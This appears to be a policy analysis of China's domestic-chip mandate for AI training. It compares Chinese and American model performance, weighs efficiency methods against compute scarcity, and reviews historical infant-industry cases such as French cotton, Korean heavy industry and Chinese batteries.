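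LongCat-2.0 is good but not at the frontier. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Meituan scored it at 59.5, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, it scored 70.8, against 73.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.9 for Opus 4.8. Meituan measured LongCat-2.0's scores itself and took the others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham reports that third-party tests rate the model lower, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

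LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November and was again trained entirely on domestic chips, according to 秦's *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (2026). It has the same number of parameters and can also process images. Memory was still the problem. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that the team rearranged the work to keep most of the traffic inside a superpod, and moved the image-reading part out of the main training process. Meituan says this raised output per chip by 86% over a simpler standard method when it tuned the model on very long texts.

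LongCat-2.5 falls between Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, in Meituan's tests, according to Caixin. That would put it roughly three to six months behind Anthropic's Opus line. It is further behind Anthropic's best models, because Anthropic also sells a stronger line called Fable.

### China Telecom, ByteDance and Zhipu

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trained a smaller model and documented it more fully. Its Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's model-building framework, and published a 32-page technical report on the design, cluster and post-training, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). It published the weights before formally launching the model on 4 December, IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练*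 (2026) reported.

The team limited the model to 300 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active because it wanted the model to work as an agent, calling itself many times in a row, so that even small delays add up. It also designed the model around the chip's relatively slow vector operations (calculations on single rows of numbers). Chi and Xu report that these changes and a better training system raised training speed by 15% to 30%. Huawei also credits the fast links between the chips, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

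If Xing was trained on as many tokens as LongCat-2.0, its run took about 3.6×10^24 FLOPs, roughly a third as much computing as LongCat's. That would take about a month on 8,192 chips as fast as the 910C, under the same assumptions about utilization and stoppages that reproduce the 49-day figure for Kimi K3.

Xing ranks well on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. In the November tables, it tied with Tencent's Hy3 for third place on agent tasks with 96.2 points, 0.4 behind the leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, 智东西 reports. Scores this close to 100 and to one another are little help in judging which model is better. The coding scores are further apart. Xing came third there with 73.3 points, ten ahead of the next model, but that was a July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had since replaced.

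ByteDance has also trained models on domestic chips, though not its main commercial ones, as far as is known. In December 2026 its Seed research team said it had completed pre-training of its open-weight Seed-OSS series on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). ByteDance did not name the chip or give the size of the cluster. It described the work as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of domestic chips.

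The evidence for Zhipu's GLM models is thinner. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), an article from mid-June, covers five models that used domestic chips, including Zhipu's image generator, GLM-Image. Image generators usually need far less computing than flagship language models. The article also says that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, which would include Zhipu's language models at the time. GLM-5.3-Flash's first place on SuperCLUE is therefore not evidence of what domestic chips can do, unless Zhipu shows that it trained the model on them.

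### DeepSeek's V4 and V5

Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict. Huawei announced support for the model on the day of its release, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Shen writes that the larger version, V4-Pro, used domestic chips only for inference. Reuters and Shen could both be partly right, because "training" can mean generating practice data or scoring answers, which is close to inference. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips could serve its customers and handle much of its post-training, but finds no evidence that it pre-trained V4 on them.

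In June 2026 a different team, made up of Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen, post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips and updated all of its parameters, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The Shenzhen government announced the result and did not list DeepSeek among the participants. The experiment shows that Ascend chips can post-train a very large model that someone else has already pre-trained, but without scores for the adjusted model, we can't tell whether the post-training improved V4-Pro.

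DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train a model entirely on Huawei's chips. The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported in November that DeepSeek would use Ascend chips to train V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the core hardware.

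DeepSeek would probably need more chips to train a model the size of Kimi K3 than the 16,000 it has reportedly been allocated. Cunningham estimates that training a model that size in 90 days takes about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs. With 16,000 it would take about five months, or half that in FP8, and those chips couldn't serve customers in the meantime.

### How far behind the American models

Chinese models are close to the American frontier by most public measures. Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A model can be close on an overall index, which averages many skills, and much further behind on one of them. Both estimates use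 released models, and the American labs have stronger unreleased ones.

Cunningham writes that Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs. A three-month gap therefore mostly reflects how well Chinese labs do when they can get around the mandate, and is weak evidence that the mandate does no harm.

Distillation is the other complication. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If a lab did this, part of its model's ability came from computing that an American company paid for. If Epoch AI is right that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, it could offset most of the Ascend 950DT's nearly fourfold disadvantage against the H200 in training. A lab that distilled could then roughly match one that had better chips but didn't distill.

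ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training, gave a related reason why his team does not distil. Adding trillions of tokens from a stronger model during post-training can improve a model quickly, he said, but its developers can then no longer tell how good their pre-training was, 第一财经 reports. Outsiders who judge a model by its benchmark scores have the same problem, with less information. This applies to LongCat and Xing as well as to Kimi, since domestic chips are weakest at pre-training and good post-training data could hide a poor result there.

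### Domestic chips against Nvidia within China

Comparing labs inside China removes some of these difficulties, because they recruit from the same pool of engineers, face the same regulators and can learn from the same published methods. The natural comparison is between LongCat-2.0, which was trained on domestic chips, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was probably trained on Nvidia chips. K3 is the stronger model, and many Western commentators consider it a frontier model.

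But K3 also used more than twice as much training compute, assuming both models were trained on the same amount of text. At the speed Meituan reported, its cluster could have done that much computation in under three months. Weak chips made a larger run slow and awkward for Meituan, but not impossible.

The companies want different things from their models, too. Meituan, a late entrant, founded its LongCat team in 2023 and released its first model only in late 2025, The Standard reports. Its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors in August that the company's AI would support its main business and that Meituan would not become a "token factory". Moonshot's whole business is its models. China Telecom capped the size of its Xing model to make it quick and cheap to run.

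Factors other than chips also separate well-funded Chinese labs from the frontier. ByteDance has had access to tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips abroad, yet Zhu said there was still a fairly large gap between his team and the leading American labs. 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) quotes him attributing the gap to those labs' head start, research and engineering experience, and resources. The Seed team also thinks those labs may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them produced by other models. That is more than five times as many as LongCat-2.0 was trained on, and producing the synthetic half could mean generating some 1,000 trillion tokens and discarding most of them.

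Two selection effects distort the comparison between domestic and Nvidia chips, in opposite directions. Strong labs with access to Nvidia chips have little reason to train their flagship models on Ascend, so the models trained on Ascend tend to come from companies with less experience or under more official pressure. This makes the chips look worse than they are. But companies announce the runs that work, which makes the chips look better. DeepSeek's failure became public only through unnamed sources, and other labs may have had failures that never became public.

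Chinese chips can complete a training run of about 10^25 FLOPs, which was in doubt in 2025. The evidence also suggests that a company without a top research team can use them to build a model that competes with the smaller, faster models of China's leading labs. There is no reliable figure for how many months the chips set a lab back. By Meituan's own numbers, LongCat-2.5 was three to six months behind Claude Opus, while Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind the best models on sale. The difference between those gaps suggests that the chips cause a delay of up to three months, but the tests differ and Meituan ran its own.

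DeepSeek's V5 could be a better comparison in 2027, because a lab that switches chips keeps much the same staff and aims. Alibaba may be another, since 第一财经 reported in November that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its own chip unit. If V5 arrives on time and DeepSeek keeps its place among Chinese labs, that would count against the claim that domestic chips hold back a strong lab. A late or weak V5 would be harder to interpret, because the American rule on rented computing will be restricting DeepSeek's rivals at the same time, and DeepSeek might have struggled with V5 on any chip.

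## Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

Meituan and China Telecom both redesigned their models to get more out of weak chips. Some people argue more broadly that a shortage of chips makes Chinese labs more efficient than rivals with plenty of them. If they are right, greater efficiency would partly offset the harm from a mandate that leaves labs short of compute.

### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes expensive relative to the others, firms focus on inventing ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks was thinking mainly of labour, since higher wages lead firms to look for labour-saving machines. A Chinese AI lab is short of compute, so the theory predicts that it will assign more researchers to saving compute and fewer to other things, such as better training data.

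W. E. G. Salter objected to the theory of induced innovation in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), arguing that firms gain from cutting any cost, whether or not it has risen. The usual reply is that a firm has a limited number of researchers and must choose where to put them. On this account, induced innovation explains what firms invent, but it doesn't imply that a firm facing a shortage invents more or ends up ahead of one that never had the shortage.

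Labs with plenty of compute also have a strong reason to save it. A method that cut training costs by a fifth would have saved Anthropic $820 million of its $4.1 billion training bill in 2025, but would have saved a lab with a tenth of the budget only $82 million. The larger lab can afford to pay more people to look for such a method, even though the smaller one may need it more.

### How the methods save compute

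Chinese labs mostly credit their savings to three kinds of method. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only a few groups of parameters. LongCat-2.0, Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M4 all use it. M4, which MiniMax (2026) released in December, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them, about 2.4%, for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter, training M4 takes about 0.4 trillion operations per token, compared with about 16 trillion if every parameter were active.

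The real saving is much less than fortyfold, because a model that used all its parameters for every token could be far smaller and perform just as well. The idle parameters also take up memory. Storing M4's parameters at one byte each would take at least 20 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The method saves arithmetic but needs more memory and more traffic between chips.

Sparse attention reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A sparse model makes only some of these comparisons. Chi and Xu report that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said on 6 December that only about 0.2% of the data enters M4's calculations. In a text of a million tokens, the longest M4 can handle, that would mean comparing each new token with about 2,000 earlier ones. If the model picks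 the wrong 2,000, its answers get worse.

Using lower-precision numbers, such as FP8 instead of FP16, halves the memory they take up and roughly doubles the speed of many chips. But rounding errors can build up over a long training run, so labs usually keep the most sensitive steps in a higher-precision format.

### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax says a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was one of the main limits on its research. Much of that memory holds the KV cache, which stores a record of earlier text so the model doesn't have to process that text again. M4's new form of sparse attention needs a quarter as much cache per token as MiniMax's previous version. It also processes prompts about 4.5 times as fast and generates answers eight times as fast.

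A companion system moves most of the cache onto solid-state drives, which are cheaper than high-bandwidth memory but much slower. To hide the delay, it predicts which stored blocks the model's next layer will need and loads them while the chip is still working on the current layer.

Yan also said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. M4 finished pre-training about two months before its release, according to 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, so Yan may have been comparing the tuned system with its first working version. Large gains from that kind of start are not unusual, as AMD's hundredfold speed-up on DeepSeek V4 showed. It is unclear what Yan counted as efficiency, but if pre-training was already over, the gain cannot be a cut in the compute that pre-training took.

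MiniMax's comparison with Nvidia's hardware involves different models as well as different chips. At 100 tokens a second for each user, M4 on a 950DT produces three times as much output per chip as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300. But M4 is an open-weight model, so the owner of a GB300 could run it too. If the GB300 is about three times as fast as the 950DT at inference, as Cunningham estimates, M4 might produce about nine times as much output on a GB300 as Kimi does. The gain could be smaller, since MiniMax designed M4 for chips with little memory.

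Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and said the biggest constraint in building it was limited computing power. The shortage showed, for example, in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of its pre-training compute on this and wants to raise the share to 50%. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) reports that the gains had not levelled off at 20%.

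In 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), MiniMax's Yan Junjie calls extreme efficiency a precondition for pushing the frontier as well as a way to save money. The lab he describes puts whatever it saves into more training, and would have used more chips if it had them. 有机大橘子 reports that MiniMax's M4 came 12th on the Artificial Analysis index, behind 11 closed models and level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a strong result for MiniMax's budget, but it does not put the company ahead of richer labs.

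### What changed after the export controls

There is some evidence that American controls changed what Chinese developers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) combined policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and patents with activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Among other things, it measured how often developers "forked" a language-model project, or made their own copy to modify. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around controls on advanced chips.

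Chinese research also shifted after the October 2022 controls towards compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently, speeding up inference and running them on small devices, as Hicks's theory predicts. But Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not show that the controls caused it. ChatGPT came out the following month, and interest in cheaper models would probably have grown in China anyway. Forks are also a poor measure of efficiency, because copying a project does not show that anyone trained a better model with less compute.

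The study is about US restrictions. China's mandate can add to this effect only where it leaves labs with fewer chips than the US rules already do.

### Whether richer labs would have found the methods anyway

The basic efficiency methods are older than the American chip controls and mostly came from companies that were not short of compute. Google researchers built very large mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, and OpenAI published a form of sparse attention in 2019. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a common 8-bit format for AI in September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls.

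Chinese labs have still contributed a good deal. CSIS judged in early 2025 that some of DeepSeek's methods were new, while American firms had already found others and kept them private. It also judged that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Prices have followed a similar pattern. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, when the cheapest such model was Google's.

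DeepSeek's skill at saving compute comes from its parent company as well as from scarcity. The parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, a business in which firms spend heavily on making their computers faster. By mid-2022, before the controls, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and only four other Chinese companies had that many. So although DeepSeek was short of chips by American standards, it had more than most Chinese companies.

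The strongest recent evidence that rich labs economise too comes from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms and said he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't see data on its rivals' training runs, so the comparison is a guess.

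Some writers deny that China has any lead in efficiency. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 are strong evidence of one, and that most claims of a lead come from miscounting chips. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example. Its reported cost of about $5.6 million covers only the final training run, which used 2.788 million chip-hours, priced at an assumed $2 an hour. That run would have kept DeepSeek's roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips busy for less than three days, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

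The essay also argues that people who think a shortage of compute strengthens labs should welcome American rules that make training more expensive, but do not. This is a fair challenge to the claim that shortage is good for a lab overall. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a lab short of chips learns to use them more efficiently.

### Why a shared saving leaves the gap alone

A new method can help a lab catch up only while its rivals do not have it. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and a Chinese lab has 10, and the Chinese lab finds a method that does the same work with a third of the compute:

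| | American lab | Chinese lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the Chinese lab has it | 100 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Both labs have it | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |

The saving triples both labs' effective compute, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would change if the American lab left the extra compute idle, but frontier labs have not done that. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build larger models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that companies put such gains entirely into training smarter models.

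The effect in the middle row of the table doesn't last long when labs publish their work openly. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its comparable o1 model. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, was soon offering R1 at $2.40, so the public weights had already made most of the saving available abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers use Chinese open models about as readily as Chinese researchers do. They also suggest that the controls made openness more attractive to China. If so, scarcity encourages Chinese labs to publish the methods it leads them to invent, while American labs keep many of theirs secret.

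Chinese companies also borrow efficiency improvements from the United States. vLLM, a program for serving language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley, raised throughput two to four times by using memory better. Huawei has since contributed a plug-in system that lets vLLM run on its Ascend chips.

Even so, the delay caused by a constant ratio depends on how fast algorithms and compute improve. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that algorithms were improving threefold a year and compute was growing 4.6-fold, or 13.8-fold together. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods is where the leader was 10 or 11 months earlier. If only compute grew, the same tenfold gap would put the lab about 18 months behind. Shared algorithmic progress therefore shortens a follower's delay, provided the follower gets the leader's methods quickly.

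It also brings fixed targets within reach. Under the assumptions behind the 49-day estimate for a model the size of Kimi K3, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 200 days for 10^26 FLOPs, or about 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic. Domestic chips could therefore slowly complete a run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models. The forum user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models. A Chinese lab would also need compute for experiments before such a run, and it would be trying to match models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

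### Workarounds for one chip

Some of what labs learn under scarcity is useful only on the chip that caused the problem. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with the American rules. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's methods suit slow links particularly well. A lab with H100s has less to gain from those methods. DeepSeek also converted its models to whole-number arithmetic for Huawei's 910C, purely as a workaround, and the 950 series has made this unnecessary.

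China Telecom's design for Ascend's weak vector operations is similar, and so is part of LongCat's memory-saving layout. This work does not improve the model in ways that would carry over to a better chip.

M4's smaller cache is closer to a general efficiency gain. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic on Nvidia's chips too, so a model that needs less memory should be cheaper to run on almost any hardware. MiniMax's effort to make M4 run on several families of chips mainly helps a company that cannot fill its data centres with one good type of chip.

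Any lab can use lower precision, but doing so can widen the gap between labs on different chips. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 950 series. On Nvidia's Rubin chips the gain is about 4.4-fold, according to Nesov's reply to backslashN. If an American lab on Rubin and a Chinese lab on Ascend both switch, the American lab's advantage in arithmetic speed more than doubles.

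## Protected industries that caught up

Defenders of China's mandate expect its chipmakers to catch up if enough customers have to buy from them for long enough. Economists call this old idea infant-industry protection, in which a government temporarily shields a new domestic industry from foreign rivals so that it can learn to compete. Alexander Hamilton argued for it in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany, both with the cotton industry in mind.

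It is hard to test whether protection helps an industry catch up. An industry that thrives after protection might have thrived without it, and governments may pick industries that were about to grow. The best studies look for a comparison group that got less protection or none. Economists have done this for French cotton, South Korean heavy industry and Chinese car batteries. China's high-speed train industry is also a well-known success, but it is harder to say how it would have done under a different policy.

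### Learning by doing

Infant-industry protection usually relies on learning by doing, which means that a firm's cost per unit falls as the total number of units it has ever made rises. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, after noticing that aeroplanes took less and less labour to build. The usual formula is:

*cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (total units made so far)^(−b)*

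The larger *b* is, the faster the cost falls. Economists usually quote the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), which is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of total output. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a learning rate of 9.2% for electric-car batteries, which makes *b* about 0.139.

Suppose a firm makes 10,000 battery packs a year, and a pack costs $10,000 at the end of the first year. At that learning rate, its costs fall like this:

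| End of year | Total packs made | Cost per pack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $9,080 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $8,245 |
| 8 | 80,000 | $7,486 |

Unless sales keep growing, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, so most of the learning comes early. If a government rule had tripled the firm's sales from the start, the firm would have made 240,000 packs by the end of year 8, at a cost of about $6,420 each, 14% less than without the rule. Captive customers lower costs, but at this learning rate they would not close a large cost gap on their own.

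Savings from scale differ from savings from learning because they depend on how much a factory makes now, not on its total past output. If a factory costs $100 million a year to keep open, that adds $10,000 to each pack when it makes 10,000 a year and $5,000 when it makes 20,000. The saving disappears if output falls back. A protected firm that has only gained scale may therefore lose its advantage as soon as its captive customers leave, while a firm that has learned to waste less material keeps the benefit.

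Learning doesn't always justify government help, because a firm that expects its costs to fall can accept losses for a few years and earn the money back later. The case for help is stronger if the firm can't borrow enough to cover those losses, or if others get most of the benefit. Barwick and colleagues estimate that CATL, China's largest battery maker, keeps only 22% of the gains from its extra experience. The rest goes mostly to other companies and to car buyers, much as rival labs benefit when one lab fixes Ascend's software.

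### French cotton spinning

Britain and France had similar cotton industries in the mid-18th century. British inventors then mechanized spinning, and by 1790 Britain had an estimated 18,000 spinning jennies, compared with 900 in France. British law banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, so French firms could not simply buy the know-how. When Napoleon's blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

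Napoleon declared the blockade in late 1806 and closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. Weavers in the French Empire had to use yarn from the Continent or pay for smuggled British yarn. Napoleon wanted to damage the British economy, not to promote cotton, which relied on imported fibre. He put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. French cotton spinning therefore grew without the government having chosen it as a promising industry.

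The blockade also protected some places much more than others, and Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this variation to measure its effect. British traders could still smuggle goods through Spain and the Mediterranean, so the south of France was not much harder to reach than before. Northern France is across the Channel from Britain, but British goods now had to take long detours to get there.

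In an earlier version, Juhász (2015) worked out the smuggling routes from ship movements in Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, and calculated how far each department (a French administrative district) was from London before and during the wars. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land because shipping was much cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász treated each department's increase like a tariff and compared departments with large and small increases.

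The Empire's spinning capacity rose from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, with the most striking growth along the Channel. Juhász ranked the departments by how much their distance from London had risen. Capacity grew more in a department three-quarters of the way up this ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, by an estimated amount about equal to the average department's total capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that some other effect of the war on northern industry explains the result.

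The cotton industry stayed in the places that the blockade had protected. For each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of protection, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six extra in 1887. Spinning in the south shrank, which is hard to explain if British methods were simply spreading across France.

These regional results do not show that French mills could survive without protection, because France and Britain put up trade barriers against each other after the wars. Some of the northern growth may also have been industry that moved from the south. Exports are better evidence. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter afterwards. Cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828, and French exports were growing relative to British ones.

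This was expensive for buyers. In the northern department of Eure, a common grade of yarn sold for two to three times its London price before the blockade, partly because raw cotton had also become expensive. Juhász does not compare these costs with the later gains, so the study does not show that France as a whole had a net gain. Departments with more spinning had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but Juhász found no clear difference from 1896 onwards.

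Juhász also warns that France already had most of what it needed for mechanized spinning, and that protection can be an extremely blunt tool in places that lack it. In an American Economic Association article (2018), Juhász adds that countries may now reach the frontier faster than France did, because companies move technology and people between countries much more easily. In this view, the infant-industry argument really works only for countries behind the frontier.

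### South Korea's heavy industry

South Korea's government launched its heavy and chemical industry drive in January 1973. President Richard Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. The drive covered steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had doubted that the country could succeed in these industries. The World Bank had helped block a Korean steel mill in 1969 because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that the country would do better to import steel and make other things.

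Most of the help was financial. State-directed loans had interest rates about five percentage points below normal, and firms in the chosen industries could take a five-year tax holiday or other tax breaks and paid little or no duty on many imported inputs. But *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes no rule that forced customers to buy Korean products, and finds that trade barriers protected the chosen industries less than other manufacturers. The drive is therefore good evidence about subsidies but weaker evidence about forcing customers to buy domestic products.

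Lane compared the chosen industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973 and at different rates afterward. The drive ended because of President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979, not because the industries had succeeded or failed, so Lane could also study what happened after the government withdrew most of its help. As a check, Lane compared Korea's exports with those of the same industries in other countries.

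Output in the industries Korea chose grew by 128% relative to other manufacturers, or by about 77% in a second set of data that covers more years but groups industries more broadly. Output per worker was about 17% higher, and prices nearly 10% lower. Korea was about 11 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in products the drive covered. The government wanted heavy industry to provide half of manufactured exports by 1980, and it provided more than half by 1983.

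The industries kept their lead after 1979, and their export advantage kept growing, so judging the policy in its last year would have missed much of its effect. The result is weakest for productivity. Lane estimates that from 1980 to 1986 the chosen industries' plants were only 0% to 6% ahead of others in total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

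Lane also looked for learning by doing, controlling for the size of each industry and plant to separate it from scale. Costs fell as total past output rose, and fell faster in the chosen industries. But these are correlations, and Lane does not treat them as proof that experience caused the savings.

Companies that bought from the chosen industries, as AI labs buy from chipmakers, also did well. Lane estimates that if an industry outside the drive got one percentage point more of its inputs from the chosen industries, its output grew by about 4.4% more.

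Lane did not add up what the drive cost, or work out whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Investment in other industries did not fall, which is some reassurance. The planners also copied much of their plan from Japan, so they may have picked industries that were ready to grow. Lane answers that foreign lenders, who had money at stake, did not expect those industries to grow.

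### China's battery whitelist

From January 2016 to June 2019, Chinese buyers could get a subsidy for an electric car only if its battery came from a supplier on a government whitelist, and every company on the list was Chinese. Carmakers could still use batteries from Panasonic of Japan or LG and Samsung of South Korea, but buyers of those cars got no subsidy. The share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from under 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. This is the closest of the four cases to the chip mandate, because it pushed companies to build their products around a domestic part that was worse value at the time.

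Barwick and colleagues studied the effect using sales in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020. Carmakers keep their battery contracts secret, so the researchers inferred the cost of each battery from the car's price by subtracting the cost of the rest of the car and the estimated profit margins of the carmaker and the battery supplier.

To estimate how experience affects this cost, the researchers used differences in experience that government policy had created. Some suppliers sold batteries for cars that happened to get generous subsidies, and the whitelist suddenly gave Chinese suppliers more business. A simple comparison of cost and experience would overstate the benefit of experience, because companies with low costs sell more and so gain more experience. The researchers also controlled for scale, raw material prices, carmakers' own experience and technical progress across the industry.

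The January 2025 draft gave lower estimates, with a learning rate of 7.5% and learning accounting for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs. The later version has the 9.2% rate, and SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* (2025), a summary from a Stanford University research centre, puts learning's share at 42%. Industry-wide progress accounted for another 34%. Even on the higher estimate, more than half of the fall came from something other than a supplier's own experience.

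Much of the learning is about reducing waste. Engineers have to tune hundreds of settings in a battery factory, and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada threw away 80% to 90% of its output at first and took years to cut that to 15%. Barwick and colleagues compare this to semiconductor manufacturing, where engineers also learn mainly by adjusting the process.

Chinese battery makers survived the end of the whitelist. The government dropped it in 2019 after complaints from foreign companies and governments, and the domestic share of the Chinese market then slipped. But Chinese companies were winning customers abroad, where no Chinese rule applied. Almost no electric models outside China used Chinese batteries in 2016, but 4% did in 2019 and 11% in 2020. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a protected industry could compete without protection,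 although Chinese subsidies for car buyers still helped the battery makers at home until 2022.

The policy raised prices for Chinese car buyers. Carmakers lost money at first and gained later, as domestic batteries became cheaper. SCCEI reports that Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost about $7.64 billion because production moved away from Japanese and Korean companies that were more efficient at the time.

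Barwick and colleagues' simulations suggest that China as a whole avoided a loss only because the government introduced the whitelist in 2016, when Chinese suppliers were early on the learning curve and extra sales cut their costs fastest. If the government had introduced it in 2021 instead, Chinese consumers would have lost more than battery makers gained. These results come from a model of how companies set prices, so they are less certain than the rise in Chinese suppliers' market share.

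Battery makers also gained a lot of experience from subsidies that ignored where a battery came from. In the same model, subsidies to car buyers worldwide would have raised electric car sales by 28% alone, and learning alone would have raised them by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because each extra sale made later batteries cheaper. China's battery makers therefore caught up in a fast-growing market, and the whitelist was not the only reason they grew.

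### High-speed trains

China set out to buy foreign high-speed train technology and learn from it. In 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. Foreign companies could take part only if they worked with a Chinese manufacturer and taught it to build the trains. The ministry ran almost the whole national railway, so a company that refused would lose most of the Chinese market. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won orders. Siemens of Germany bid too high and lost, then returned with a cheaper offer the next year.

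The Kawasaki contract shows how the transfer worked. Of the 60 trains, three came complete from Japan, six came as kits for Chinese workers to assemble, and the Chinese partner built the other 51. The state railway, and through it passengers and taxpayers, had to buy the trains, but these used a proven foreign design from the start, so they did not have to put up with poor domestic trains while the manufacturers learned.

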